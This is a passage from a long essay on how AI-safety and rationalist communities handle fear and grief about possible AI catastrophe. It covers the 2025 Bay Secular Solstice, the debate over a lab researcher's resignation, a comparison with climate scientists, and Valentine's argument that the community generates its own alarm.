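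Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had never promised to help with this. He had conceded that pain from a burned hand doesn't depend on anyone's expectations, and that some suffering may be equally direct. Elsewhere in the comments, he said that how to avoid feeling awful while the world ends was an "incredibly different question." He claimed little expertise on it, but said he had been helped by spending a bit more money and worrying less about preserving a new relationship. A doctoral student in clinical psychology gave Cole more practical advice, recommending self-compassion exercises because they don't assume the worry is out of proportion to the threat. The three methods may therefore help people who are about to do something foolish without doing much for those who are quietly miserable.

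The sharpest criticism concerned Yudkowsky's contempt for people who ask how he copes. David Gross thought a journalist might ask sincerely, since anyone who takes the warnings seriously will eventually have to cope and could learn from someone who started early. Yudkowsky answered that he treats a worried journalist quite differently from one who sees him as a curiosity. He said he can usually hear the difference, though he might be overestimating his ability to do so. Another critic replied that deciding in advance who deserves contempt saves time but also means missing whatever those people know. Someone trying to warn the public could also lose a willing listener this way.

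A listener who strongly dislikes drama may see it where there is little, as Yudkowsky's own historical example shows. He approved of President Truman's anger at Robert Oppenheimer for making the atomic bomb a story about his own remorse. A reader looked up the meeting and found that Truman had reacted to a single sentence, Oppenheimer's remark that he felt he had blood on his hands. That sentence alone is weak evidence of self-absorption. A reply pointed to a wider pattern in Oppenheimer's behavior, but agreed that Truman might not have known of it.

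### Calm in front of other people

People choose composure freely only if they could drop it without bad consequences. Hutchinson lists several reasons why people around her rarely discuss their feelings about AI. They have no social script for it, they don't want to sound "extreme or crazy" or callous, and it is lonely to open up to someone who turns out not to share the feeling. But she gives her own horror as the biggest reason, along with a wish not to upset others, so by her account people stay silent at least as much to protect themselves as to obey a rule.

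The resulting calm can still mislead colleagues. One of her friends had a couple of months of low mood and depression when AI progressed faster than expected. Another will mostly look fine to people at work, but he compares his life to crossing a very high glass bridge, where everything seems normal until he looks down.

At AI companies, the audience includes reporters, investors and governments. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned and was leaving the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes him as adding that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible"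 but express fear privately.

If Coxon is right, senior staff follow a display rule in front of the press and relax it among colleagues. Nobody outside those conversations can check this. He had joined Anthropic only in July and worked on training models, not on alignment (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). But he had little to gain, and he gave up his equity to leave (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*).

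Several of Coxon's former colleagues supported his account, but they did so under their own names, which shows that they were not hiding their fear. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, gave his odds of more than 10% in a reply to Coxon that began by calling him correct. Two other Anthropic researchers described Coxon's account as "broadly accurate", and within the week Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

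But they said these things after someone else had. paddo uses the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's term for this, a preference cascade, in which people reveal a view they had kept private once enough others have. The term fits the timing, but AI companies had talked about the threat to humanity before, so some of those who agreed may have had little to reveal. Coxon described a difference in phrasing, and the replies did differ in that way. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time "calls for extreme caution", a phrase that could apply to many kinds of risk.

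Executives have a reason to prefer the second style, because visible fear invites suspicion. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that skeptics see the industry's warnings as a way to make its products seem all-powerful. Coxon felt he had to deny that his post was a marketing stunt, and Solnit reports that some people suggested it was one anyway. An executive who sounds terrified may therefore persuade fewer people than one who sounds concerned.

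Two months later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

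Mills's sources spoke anonymously. That may show that expressing worry openly is risky for employees, but people who discuss unreleased models also have confidentiality reasons to withhold their names. The article doesn't show what share of the staff agrees with them.

Her report is also somewhat at odds with Coxon's statement, since he heard senior people express fear in private, while her sources think executives don't grasp the danger. Both could be true of different people. Some employees may also see only their bosses' composure and assume it reflects everything they feel. That would be pluralistic ignorance, where people misjudge what others privately feel.

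### A comparison with climate scientists

Climate scientists also spend their working days on a catastrophe that much of the public doubts. *Keeping the heart a long way from the brain* (Head and Harada, 2017) examined how a sample of Australian climate scientists managed their emotions. The scientists emphasized their dispassion, suppressed painful feelings, joked, and switched off from work when they could.

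Head and Harada trace these habits to the social norms of science, the strong influence of climate denial, and scientists' wish to protect themselves and their families. The first two bear on credibility. According to a Lancaster University blog post (2018), researchers who bring emotion into their reports risk their standing as objective scholars, and a hostile critic will readily point this out. The wish for protection is closer to Hutchinson's reason for looking away.

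Suppressing their feelings enabled the scientists to persevere. This is some of the best support for composure from outside AI, although the study had no comparison group of scientists who expressed their feelings freely. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (2024) quotes one interviewee, who compared the habit to how most people know they will die but don't think about it every day.

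Another said that anyone discouraged by the public attacks is "no longer a climate scientist". The review treats this as a double bind, since scientists must stay stoic under attack or risk losing the right to the title. This stoicism hides a lot of distress. In a survey of 92 scientists from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the review also covers, 61% reported anxiety, grief or distress about climate change, and 21% felt it frequently. The review suggests that constantly suppressing emotion may wear people out, but adds that researchers have not yet studied the consequences well.

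Climate scientists can point to warming that has already happened, and few of them work for the companies that cause it, whereas an alarmed employee of an AI company has less to point to and an employer to consider. The penalty for showing fear is similar, though. Climate scientists who spoke openly about their emotions were told that they were spreading doom and were not impartial, according to Islands Business' *‘We have emotions too’*, and people in AI who get called "doomers" risk no longer being taken seriously. Three of the scientists replied in a journal that embracing their emotions was necessary for doing good science. Head and Harada also concluded that scientists' anxiety, fear and loss need to be acknowledged and discussed, even though the people they studied had kept working by putting those feelings aside.

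## Showing fear and grief together, and the pressure to look worried

People who want these communities to grieve openly point first to loneliness. *An appeal to people who are smarter than me* was written by a frightened user of the Effective Altruism Forum who had read that everyone they love would die within three years, within ten, or in the late 2030s, and also that there was nothing to worry about. The writer compared this to getting diagnoses from about thirty doctors, and couldn't talk about it with friends or family, who found the subject ridiculous.

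People whose colleagues share their fear can still be lonely. Hutchinson hadn't thought of the silence around her as harmful until someone pointed out how unnatural it can feel. In *Feelings about the end of the world*, she argues that such an enormous prospect is harder to come to terms with alone. One of her friends sometimes cries when thinking about what the future might look like. Another struggles with ordinary decisions because they can no longer picture what being a parent will involve as a child grows up.

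Unspoken grief may also make people think less clearly. Someone who can't bear a feeling will try to escape it, and the quickest ways are to believe something more pleasant or think about something else. Ruby (2025), in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, suspects that humanity is in danger largely because so many people do this.

### Making room for grief

Ruby, a LessWrong writer, compares expecting doom to having a loved one who is terminally ill and has a small, uncertain number of years left, except that everybody has the illness. Ruby had also lost the unusual hope that technology would soon let people live for thousands of years. Ruby had recently become a parent and couldn't promise that the child would even reach adolescence.

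The guide's advice is a personal version of acceptance and commitment therapy and related treatments. Ruby accepts the feeling without accepting the situation. A person may legitimately change a painful emotion by changing the world or by making their beliefs more accurate, but not by deceiving themselves or filling every hour with distractions. When they can do neither, they should let the feeling stay and carry on with ordinary activities such as dinner. Ruby thinks almost any emotion is tolerable, and finds that feelings of doom fade into the background more often when left alone. Life also still has good things in it, and giving them up would be like losing $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire and then burning the last thousand.

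A former hospice worker on LessWrong gave this approach some support, recalling that the patients most at peace were usually those who had fully accepted that they would die. But one of Ruby's readers found the comparison with cancer odd, because a patient's prognosis is based on what happened to many earlier patients and nobody has observed an extinction by AI. Another thought the guide would need to be substantially different for someone with a much lower p(doom) than Ruby, who puts it at perhaps 90–95%.

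Grief can also distort judgment. Ruby acknowledges that depression makes every forecast gloomier, and that being certain of doom can be oddly comfortable because bad news then hurts less. An illness and a run of AI news made the prospect of dying feel real to one commenter, who then had panic attacks for months. So clear thinking is a reason to grieve only if the grief doesn't end up determining the forecast.

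### Why Arnold wanted a darker Solstice

Ruby's method is one that a person can practice alone. Raymond Arnold tried to do something similar with a theater full of people.

The Secular Solstice began in 2011, when Arnold and 19 friends met in a New York apartment. The ceremony usually moves from light into darkness and back to light. Arnold had left the planning to others for years, and since 2022 he had doubted that the event could deal with human extinction in a psychologically healthy way. He took charge again in 2025 because AI was advancing so fast.

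Arnold thought that a ritual which asks whether humanity will survive has to allow for the answer "no". His *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025) describes two honest options. The organizers could face that answer at least once, or someone could stand up and say they wouldn't ask the question because they didn't know how 500 people could face it healthily. He chose the first, partly because he expected many people to be carrying grief they had never dealt with.

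Arnold says he didn't want to convert anyone to his pessimism, and he guessed that fewer than a quarter of attendees shared it. He hoped that grieving in advance would make people less influenced by vague fear and help those who were unsure what to think to reason more clearly afterward. He also wanted to show attendees several healthy ways of living with the prospect and to end with as much hope as he could manage. Because he considers the ceremony's structure "somewhat-hypnotic", he thought organizers should take care not to use it to push their beliefs on people.

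He held three rehearsals and tried to invite people the theme was likely to put off. He was still changing things half an hour before the doors opened, and he reworked one speech with a person who had felt alienated at the dress rehearsal. That person later told him the final versions had worked.

### The night of December 6, 2025

Nearly 500 people came to The Freight, a music venue in Berkeley. Royster describes a live band, a 28-person choir and organizers hurrying through the lobby with battery-powered fairy lights. The audience began by singing Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life", followed by "Bring the Light", one of the songs written for Solstices. Between songs, Arnold talked about the Cold War origins of the carol "Do You Hear What I Hear?", and a later speaker described having a dead friend cryogenically preserved. The chandeliers dimmed a little with each more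 somber piece.

Arnold sat down on the edge of the dark stage. His voice broke as he whispered, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He told the audience that this could be the last Solstice, and the next song was "The Last Lifeboat".

After that, the songs and speeches, with titles such as "Not Resigned" and "Brighter than Today", became more defiant, the house lights came up, and people switched their fairy lights back on. About two hours in, Robert Miles, an AI safety researcher with a popular YouTube channel, read his adaptation of a 1948 essay by C. S. Lewis on living under the threat of nuclear war. Lewis wanted people to be doing sensible and human things when the bomb came, and Miles applied this to AI, listing working, teaching, singing, playing with children and calling an elected representative. Miles added the phone call, which extends Lewis's advice on how to wait for a disaster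 to include trying to prevent it.

Several members of the community then spoke about "Living in a Possibly Doomed World". Yudkowsky made his "skill issue" remark during this part, so even an evening built around grief included some composure. Arnold had wanted someone to say that they weren't working on AI risk at all, which he considers a legitimate choice. A few people thought about speaking but didn't, because the mood felt wrong to them. That is a weakness in a program meant to offer a range of responses, since the people most at odds with its mood were the least likely to speak.

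Arnold had found another gap three months earlier, when he gave the script to Anthropic's model Claude and asked what was missing. Claude's answer was the unglamorous daily work of trying to solve a problem without knowing whether the effort will succeed. Arnold agreed, but he cut the segment about it because the evening was already too long.

The night ended with his song "Five Thousand Years", in which people leave Earth and wave goodbye to the dying sun.

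### Who felt better and who felt worse

Arnold wrote his follow-up before the feedback forms came back. He had already received warm thanks from MIRI people, Anthropic employees and people who rarely think about AI, but he assumed he hadn't yet heard from the unhappy attendees. He knew that some people had left midway because the event seemed too despairing, and so had missed the part he designed to help them.

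He had told people that they could step outside during the dark part. He thought his biggest mistake was not adding, as that part began, that it might be intense and that he had worked hard to make sure they left better off than they came. He acknowledged that he had done "a dangerous thing", apologized to anyone it had hurt, and offered to talk with them. Anyone who left feeling worse could have their money back.

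One attendee who stayed to the end called the evening "Depression as a service". It brought up grief and anger they thought they had already processed, and the hopeful ending seemed weakly argued after what came before. They went home angry and sad, whereas the 2024 Solstice had left them defiant. They were still glad Arnold had tried it, but doubted they should attend another one this dark.

The party afterward at Lighthaven made things worse for this person. Arnold had announced quiet conversations around the firepits for anyone who needed to recover, but other guests had taken all the firepits and the noise made it hard to redirect people. The attendee looked for the conversations but never really managed to join one. Instead they met people who hadn't been to the Solstice, including a few who had come to mock it. Some people apparently needed a calmer hour after singing together and didn't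 get it. Arnold later regretted not putting up more and bigger signs.

Once he had feedback, Arnold told Royster by email that a small minority had felt "alienated" or "annoyed", while many others found the event moving or even "healing". Amanda Luce had worried that an AI theme would exclude newcomers, but she walked to the party feeling seen and wrote that the service had been for "the AI Doomers". Someone who had watched from home called it beautiful in a comment under the notice for the *Livestream for Bay Secular Solstice*.

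This is the best evidence anyone has on whether a large shared ritual helps people who expect doom, but it isn't strong. The organizer reported it without figures, and it depends on who chose to respond. Arnold asked specifically to hear from people who had left early or stayed away, which should have reduced that problem. But we can't tell from comments written within days whether anyone was thinking more clearly about AI a month later.

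One LessWrong commenter had doubted in advance that there was a healthy way to believe the world will end. The commenter thought the belief might affect the mind the way a car accident affects the body, doing more or less harm but never any good. Another replied that encircled armies and besieged cities have had to keep working when most of their people were likely to die, and that some handled it better than others. The first commenter agreed, but suspected that even the best way would still feel bad. If so, an attendee who went home sad was not necessarily harmed.

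Arnold says repeating the theme every year would be a bad mistake. He told Royster it was important to do once but wouldn't be healthy as a habit. He would rather have each year's organizer speak to a different part of the audience, as Ozy Brennan did in 2024 with a Solstice about people's day-to-day lives. Some attendees who were worried about extinction felt that Brennan's event wasn't for them.

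According to *Retrospective on Copenhagen Secular Solstice 2025* (2025), the organizer left out "The Last Lifeboat" and kept the central candle burning because a lighter tone suited the group. The organizer then announced a darker event for the following year, with more about the end of the world. If organizers in many cities each decide that their group needs one dark year, people who travel between them could attend several dark events.

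### "I believe that we will win"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who was in the audience in Berkeley, agrees with Arnold that humanity is not favored to win. But the line that stayed with him was "I believe that we will win." *Little Echo* (Mowshowitz, 2025) traces it to an advertisement for the US men's soccer team at the 2014 World Cup, which the team did not win.

He was crying as he wrote the essay, but afterward he planned to watch football with friends, go to a wedding, fly home to his children and go back to work on AI. He shared his grief with thousands of readers while carrying on with his life, much as Ruby recommends.

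The slogan seems to break Yudkowsky's rule that beliefs are for being true. Mowshowitz's readers on LessWrong pointed to the rationality teacher Anna Salamon's distinction between predicting something and "believing in" it. At an early workshop, Salamon asked volunteers to write down something they believed and got answers such as "kindness" and "the environment". She first thought they were confused, but later decided that they were naming things they wanted to invest in, which is different from forecasting and compatible with it.

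One commenter explained why a group might want its members to sound more certain than they are, using the example of friends thinking of starting a band. Each friend thinks the band has a 70% chance of success if everybody stays committed and almost none if anybody quits, and each would join if the chance were above 50%. The band is therefore worth starting, unless every member expects another to quit. If they all say they are sure the band will succeed, quitting becomes more embarrassing, so they can trust one another enough to begin.

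The commenter also warned that if every member later loses faith, each may keep quiet because saying so feels like a betrayal, and the band carries on although nobody believes in it. Shows of despair could produce the same pluralistic ignorance as these shows of confidence.

*I have hope*, a reply to Mowshowitz, defines hope as thinking that success is possible and worth making more likely. Someone who puts the chance of success at 5% can have that kind of hope without exaggerating.

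### The pressure to look worried

Someone who had decided not to go to the 2025 Solstice told Arnold that rationalist culture seemed fixated on the negative. The critic thought it unhealthy that the community's biggest holiday gave people status for being vulnerably sad in front of everyone, with a bit of a contest over "how much can you make the audience cry?"

Arnold partly agreed. He thinks rationalists are about as pessimistic as the facts warrant, and so react early to many bad things, but he conceded that something might still be wrong with the culture. For example, he thought the community was right to lock down early in the Covid pandemic, but that a year later many members seemed stuck in group arrangements that were probably too cautious.

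The critic was describing an event they chose not to attend, and nobody has measured whether crying on stage raises a speaker's standing. The incentive is still plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to fake emotion. A speaker can grieve sincerely, win respect for it, and make the next speaker feel that an unemotional talk would be poorly received.

People sometimes treat visible sadness as proof of belief. One writer in these circles complained that many researchers who call an AI catastrophe plausible don't seem upset or do anything in particular about it. The writer contrasted them with Elon Musk, who stared at the table, took a deep breath and looked dejected when the podcaster Joe Rogan asked him about the danger. A commenter agreed that Musk took the risk seriously, but observed that one of his main steps had been to help found OpenAI, which looked like a questionable decision for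 safety. Musk's sadness may have shown that he meant what he said, but it didn't show that he had good judgment. When a community treats sadness as a credential, calm people have a reason to look more frightened than they are.

People can also put this pressure on themselves. One LessWrong commenter worried about not freaking out enough, reasoning that someone who truly believed in the danger would have a strong emotional response. When the commenter tried picturing the doom, they felt a calm, meditative sadness instead of panic. They were inclined to accept that a threat that isn't minutes away shouldn't trigger a fight-or-flight reaction. The commenter was checking their own emotions with no audience involved, so they were applying a feeling rule rather than a display rule. Hutchinson thinks people in effective altruism are especially likely to worry about having the "wrong" emotional reaction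 because they are so keen to do right by the world.

*Most people should probably feel safe most of the time* argues against the idea that feeling safe is irrational if AI might kill everyone soon. Its author only wants people who do feel safe to stop thinking they should force themselves to feel otherwise, and isn't trying to talk frightened people out of their fear.

Ruby comes closer to defending such a duty. The guide describes a "Looker", someone who chooses to keep looking at the doom. Ruby thinks nearly everyone looks at it too little and would rather err by looking too much to offset this slightly, even if that does some personal harm.

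One reader thought this sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder, and described a "moral OCD" in which a person reacts to everyone else's complacency by becoming an ascetic, with mental rituals for believing in doom as many hours a day as possible. The reader suggested an exercise modeled on a standard treatment for the disorder: spend one to five minutes privately making the best case that p(doom) is close to zero, since believing it for two minutes would do no harm. Ruby had recommended the same kind of therapy to people who can think of nothing but doom, but the exercise was to face the painful thoughts themselves.

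A reader can't diagnose a stranger from an essay, but the objection to the counterweight is good. An hour Ruby spends thinking about doom doesn't make anyone else think about it, and it helps only if it leads Ruby to do something.

### Despair in front of readers

In 2023 tcelferact, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked people to keep pessimistic posts about AI actionable. tcelferact was using the forum less because titles such as "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" were so hard on them emotionally. They suspected that some writers unconsciously relieve their own stress by making others feel it, but offered no evidence.

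tcelferact asked only that people consider what action readers should take as a result of what they write, and that they have a good answer. They did not have to censor a realistic assessment. Yudkowsky's letter to *Time* was harrowing, but it met this standard because it called on readers to support particular policies.

One commenter wanted the forum to put true beliefs ahead of people's feelings wherever the two conflict. tcelferact had already conceded most of this. The remaining dispute is over posts whose authors have bad news but no idea what anyone should do about it. A strict rule would keep such posts off the forum, even though a reader might know what to do. Another commenter proposed tags so that overwhelmed readers could hide pessimistic posts, but tcelferact disliked the idea of people filtering out only the bad news.

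The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought the forum was encouraging the wrong emotion. He argued that despair and resignation make people wait passively for disaster, like an animal playing dead. Playing dead can make a predator lose interest, but passivity won't stop OpenAI. Anger and moral outrage move people to act together, and he considered them a fitting response to an industry that imposes such risks on everyone. He thought effective altruists who forbid themselves outrage as unseemly are left with little except depression. He admitted that anger also hardens tribal divisions, gets in the way of objective analysis and can motivate violence. These are serious drawbacks in a community where many members work at AI companies. tcelferact did not object to outrage, provided that writers also said what they were doing about it and what they wanted from readers.

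Haggstrom (2024) argues that too much optimism may lead decision-makers to press ahead recklessly with unsafe technology, while the extra caution that comes from undue pessimism is less obviously catastrophic. But a message that is too bleak may make researchers, officials and the public give up. Haggstrom saw this second danger more clearly after Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity", because so many of the people working on alignment admire him.

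A LessWrong commenter made the same complaint about MIRI as an organization, arguing that if groups worked better when their leaders despaired openly, people would call that good morale. The commenter asked what special insight MIRI had into this, and expected to hear that despair is the accurate response to the facts. The commenter rejected that answer and suspected that despair had become a mark of group identity, since a rival "Team Optimism" had formed in response. Someone replied that this had the history backward, because optimists had avoided the arguments for years before a few people decided to be extremely blunt. That may explain why MIRI spoke as it did, but it doesn't address whether open despair from leaders helps a group work better.

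When MIRI (2023) announced new leadership, Nate Soares wrote that morale at the organization had been low in recent years and that he, at least, had seen few hopeful paths. He added that this had changed somewhat over the past year or so, as growing awareness of AI opened up new political possibilities. MIRI had not softened its public message. That same year it published "We Need to Shut it All Down", and its new communications manager, Gretta Duleba, wrote of the general public that "it's time to freak them out." One leader's remark can't establish what caused the low morale, but by his account it began to improve when there was something to do.

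## The claim that the community produces its own fear

In "Here's the Exit", posted on LessWrong in November 2022, Valentine argued that much of the community's terror starts from a pain that has nothing to do with AI. Valentine is a longtime rationalist who once worked at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught workshops on reasoning and prepared some people for careers in AI safety. He tries to explain the fear, whereas people who recommend jokes, composure or shared grief mostly take it as given and ask what to do with it.

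He was drawing on his own past. In 2015 and 2016 his life felt epic, and even how CFAR handled garbage at its workshops seemed to affect whether humanity would survive. At other times he despaired. He stopped only when he broke down, and he came close to severe depression and suicide. In 2022 he saw the talk of doom on LessWrong intensify and wanted to help readers in the state he had been in.

### From an old pain to a shared alarm

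Valentine's explanation begins with someone who carries a pain she finds unbearable, which may be much older than her interest in AI. She has learned to avoid it, and one good way for a clever person to do that is to think hard about something else.

A story about the end of the world is frightening enough to account for the dread a person already feels. When the old pain behind that dread returns, she mistakes it for fear of AI. Reading another forecast or arguing about strategy then feels like dealing with the problem, but it doesn't relieve the pain.

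Her body then reacts as if something were about to attack her. The alarm makes the story feel more real, and it can be thrilling. Since there is nothing to fight or run from, it can also give way to collapse.

Alarmed people keep the process going by alarming the people they talk to, and the ideas that frighten people most get repeated most. Valentine thought the most gripping version was one where disaster always seems barely preventable and the setbacks keep coming. He called this a "game" whose players have forgotten that they are playing. He admired how skillfully Yudkowsky combined terror with insight, but doubted that Yudkowsky meant to intensify the game.

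Valentine repeatedly denied that he was calling AI risk unreal, and he allowed that the arguments for it might be correct. But he took people's physical fear as evidence that something else was going on. He argued that if a woman's heart is pounding over a danger that nothing she does in the next few minutes will affect, she is misperceiving her situation, because she is sitting safely at a desk.

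### Addiction and "getting sober"

Valentine meant the comparison with addiction literally. In his account, people become addicted when they find a way to bear an intolerable feeling without addressing its cause. A man who feels inadequate drinks to numb the feeling, and drinks again because the cause is still there. Valentine thought many rationalists used intense thinking in the same way, to avoid noticing what they felt in their bodies.

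For Valentine, getting sober means giving up the distraction and facing the feeling behind it until the urge to escape fades. It doesn't require believing that AI is safe. When thoughts of AI come up, the person pauses, notices their feet and breathing for a few seconds, and goes on with what they were doing. Valentine advised doing this kindly and in small doses, because the pain gets worse at first, as in withdrawal.

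One reader doubted that addiction requires an intolerable feeling, since about a billion people are addicted to caffeine. Valentine replied that the two of them were probably using the word differently. The difference still affects the remedy, because if reading about doom is mostly a bad habit, a person can stop doing it at bedtime, as Cole did with *The Precipice*, without searching for an old emotional wound.

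Valentine's boldest claim was that nobody can meaningfully help with AI until they are sober, and that people who try while still caught up in the game will make things worse.

### Replies from people who fear AI

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed that decisions driven by deep fear are often counterproductive, and paying attention to his body had helped him get over his annoyance with the post. But he rejected the idea that people must choose between healing and working. He expected that nearly all the good and important work in history came from people who were still sorting themselves out. He also noticed that "process your trauma first" resembles the belief that one must track every variable for AI to go well, since under both, everything else has to wait until one task is finished.

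Valentine answered that he wasn't asking anyone to heal completely, but he saw basically no point in people working on AI risk until they had dissolved this particular pattern, or could at least notice it starting and stop it from steering them. Ngo still disagreed. The narrower demand is still a strong claim about who can do useful research, and Valentine supported it with his own experience and his impressions of other people.

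Valentine wrote that a person must be living in an illusion to be terrified by the end of the world, and that people who felt stressed about it were "hallucinating". A commenter called gjm saw no good reason to believe this of everyone. gjm would have welcomed a more modest post saying that some people's terror about AI may come from pain with other causes and telling them how to find out, and thought it plausible that many readers would benefit.

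Another reader tested the rule about minutes with a thought experiment. A man locked in a room will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit code, and at one second per attempt he needs almost 28 hours to try all 100,000 combinations. No single minute decides whether he lives, yet he is in real danger and should get started. Someone defending Valentine replied that a pounding heart won't help the man enter digits, and that he needs calm determination. This is a reasonable argument against panic, but in making it the defender concedes that a frightened person may have judged the danger correctly.

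Several readers who expected doom didn't recognize themselves in Valentine's description. One, who thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity, said their inner experience was "not even a little" like it. Another would much rather imagine people building new things than averting an apocalypse, and was disappointed that circumstances didn't allow it. Valentine told the first reader that the post wasn't written for them. If so, his theory can explain the belief in doom for only some of the people who hold it.

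Other readers found the description painfully accurate. One had been spiraling in 2018 and felt they had escaped by sheer luck. Another had spent a lot of time on AI strategy as escapism, and began to make real progress on the problem after learning to stop. This person rarely managed to stop by looking inward, as Valentine recommends. Becoming socially secure in other ways helped more, because much of their standing had depended on being someone who worried about AI.

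That comment supports the social part of Valentine's account better than the part about old pain. The same is true of a comment from a reader whose friends proclaim the end of the world whenever a new model comes out. The reader thought the friends were competing, since being more worried than the others implied being smarter and better at recognizing threats to the group.

Another, simpler explanation for some cases is that the person was already anxious and the community only gave the anxiety a subject. A commenter knew two people caught in a similar spiral about the environment and guessed that both had an anxiety disorder. On this view, someone who feels terrible even though their life is going well can cite the state of the planet as a respectable reason, and so doesn't see a doctor.

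The harshest critics objected to how Valentine argued. He had written that the need to hear an answer about the real AI problem came from addiction to the game, so asking for one apparently counted as a symptom of that addiction. One critic pointed out that the same reasoning could be used to talk a baseball fan out of loving the Red Sox. Another reader, who already limited their exposure to AI risk and valued work on trauma, felt awful and helpless while skimming the post. They thought it taught people to distrust themselves, just as the doom spiral does.

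### Salamon on what the idea of doom disrupts

Anna Salamon, who also worked at CFAR, had described similar trouble almost three years earlier without tracing it to an old pain. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Salamon (2020) drew on twelve years of conversations with perhaps a few hundred people who were starting to take seriously the idea that AI might transform or end the world. She guessed that coming to take this idea seriously often disrupts people more than losing a childhood religion does.

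Some people stopped feeling entitled to rest or small pleasures. One person who used to buy hot cocoa without a thought now wondered whether buying it meant they didn't care. Another went to the beach because they thought a good effective altruist should avoid burnout, but being there with friends, beer and a guitar no longer felt like hanging out. The friends' chatter seemed meaningless compared with what was going to happen to everyone. People also lost interest in hobbies and in their partners' lives, and a few wondered whether stakes this high made honesty optional.

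Salamon explained much of this by comparing it to losing religious faith. A believer may think getting out of bed is worthwhile because God has a plan. If she stops believing in God, getting up is still worthwhile, but she has lost her reason for thinking so and needs time to find others. Similarly, someone who learned to be honest in an ordinary world may not immediately see why honesty matters in one that could end soon.

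She thought CFAR had contributed to the problem. Her term "reality-masking" describes how people learn, often unconsciously, to hide things from themselves. As a math tutor, she once noticed she was cueing her students to act as if they understood her, which hid from her that they didn't. People running a workshop designed to get participants thinking about AI can likewise learn to remove whatever makes participants resist. Participants used to arrive saying they knew some pastime wasn't rational but liked it anyway. CFAR encouraged them to make their goals more consistent, and this sometimes removed their protection against giving their whole lives to a single cause.

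Salamon called the effect significant but not overwhelming. Her evidence is informal, and people who talk to a workshop teacher about such things may be more troubled than most. Still, many of her examples are of people who were enjoying themselves before they encountered the idea, which suggests that the idea caused some of their distress. Valentine could answer that the pain was already there but well hidden, though that would be hard to check.

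The two also differ on what to do. Salamon thinks feeling the problem viscerally often helps people do good research on it, much as physicists do better when they can picture what their equations describe. She would help people through the disorientation by introducing them to others who have been through it, and by explaining why friendships, hobbies and honesty still matter when the stakes are high.

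### "Consider chilling out in 2028"

In June 2025 Valentine published a more cautious post on the subject, and several readers who had disliked the first one welcomed the change. This time he suggested that if the situation in January 2028 still felt basically as it did in 2025, the community should pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, a standing instruction to sell a stock if its price falls to a certain level. Investors set these orders in advance because they may not think clearly when the price drops.

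Valentine suspected that warnings about AI worked like a Shepard tone, a friend's comparison for how people talk about AI. A Shepard tone is an auditory illusion made of several notes an octave apart, all rising together. As the highest note fades out, a new one fades in at the bottom, so the sound seems to climb forever without getting any higher. Valentine predicted that in 2028 people would say that the timelines had turned out a little longer but that superintelligent AI was just around the corner.

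His new guess about the old pain was also that many very smart people may have suffered as infants, before they had words or even a sense of time, because nobody held them. Such a person might still "cry" as an adult by describing the world as horrifying. When others agree that everything is doomed, she feels heard but not comforted, so she has to cry louder. He offered this as one example of what might be happening and was not attached to the details.

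His practical argument, which doesn't depend on infancy, is that frightening people makes sense if they are trapped in a burning house, but only exhausts them if the house is sinking into quicksand over several decades. A commenter knew a student who had planned to work on alignment, absorbed the message that everyone must work at full speed or die, and had a complete breakdown.

Valentine's parents remembered earlier alarms, such as the prediction that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s. A record of failed predictions is a fair reason for skepticism, but for human extinction the record is bound to look one-sided, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction.

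Most replies were about the date. One commenter said that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would prove few of them wrong. Another proposed 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power would probably have slowed by then. A third thought Valentine had it backward and that people should relax now and sprint when the end was near.

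Valentine had asked whether the people behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI takeover, expected events to move so fast or had picked a date close enough to scare readers. One of them replied that the timeline was sincere. He now put the chance at 50% by the end of 2028, about a year later than he had estimated a year before. The Shepard tone comparison predicts this shift, but an honest forecaster would also report it after a year of slower progress than expected.

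Critics also asked why anyone should blame trauma rather than an ordinary mistake if the forecasts failed. One considered themselves more traumatized than most people on LessWrong but expected AI to take much longer. Another said that the danger of building superintelligence doesn't depend on whether Geoffrey Hinton was "held as a baby". But one commenter saw some support for Valentine in the community's constant discussion of timelines. They thought the exact date matters much less for strategy than for how people feel, so they found the amount of attention it gets suspicious.

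AI progress in 2026 has made the test harder to apply. By December, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. One of Valentine's commenters had expected 2028 to look mostly like 2025, but 2026 already looks different. If "basically the same" refers to what AI can do, the test will almost certainly give no reason to pause in 2028. The Shepard tone comparison also looks weaker, because capabilities really have risen.

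But Valentine had acknowledged in 2025 that AI was advancing, and he applied the comparison to how people talk about the threat. If everyone is alive in January 2028 and more frightened than ever, he could say this is the pattern he described. The year's progress also supports the prediction that powerful AI would come soon more than the prediction that it will kill everyone, because the second also requires humans to lose control.

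### Explanations from outside

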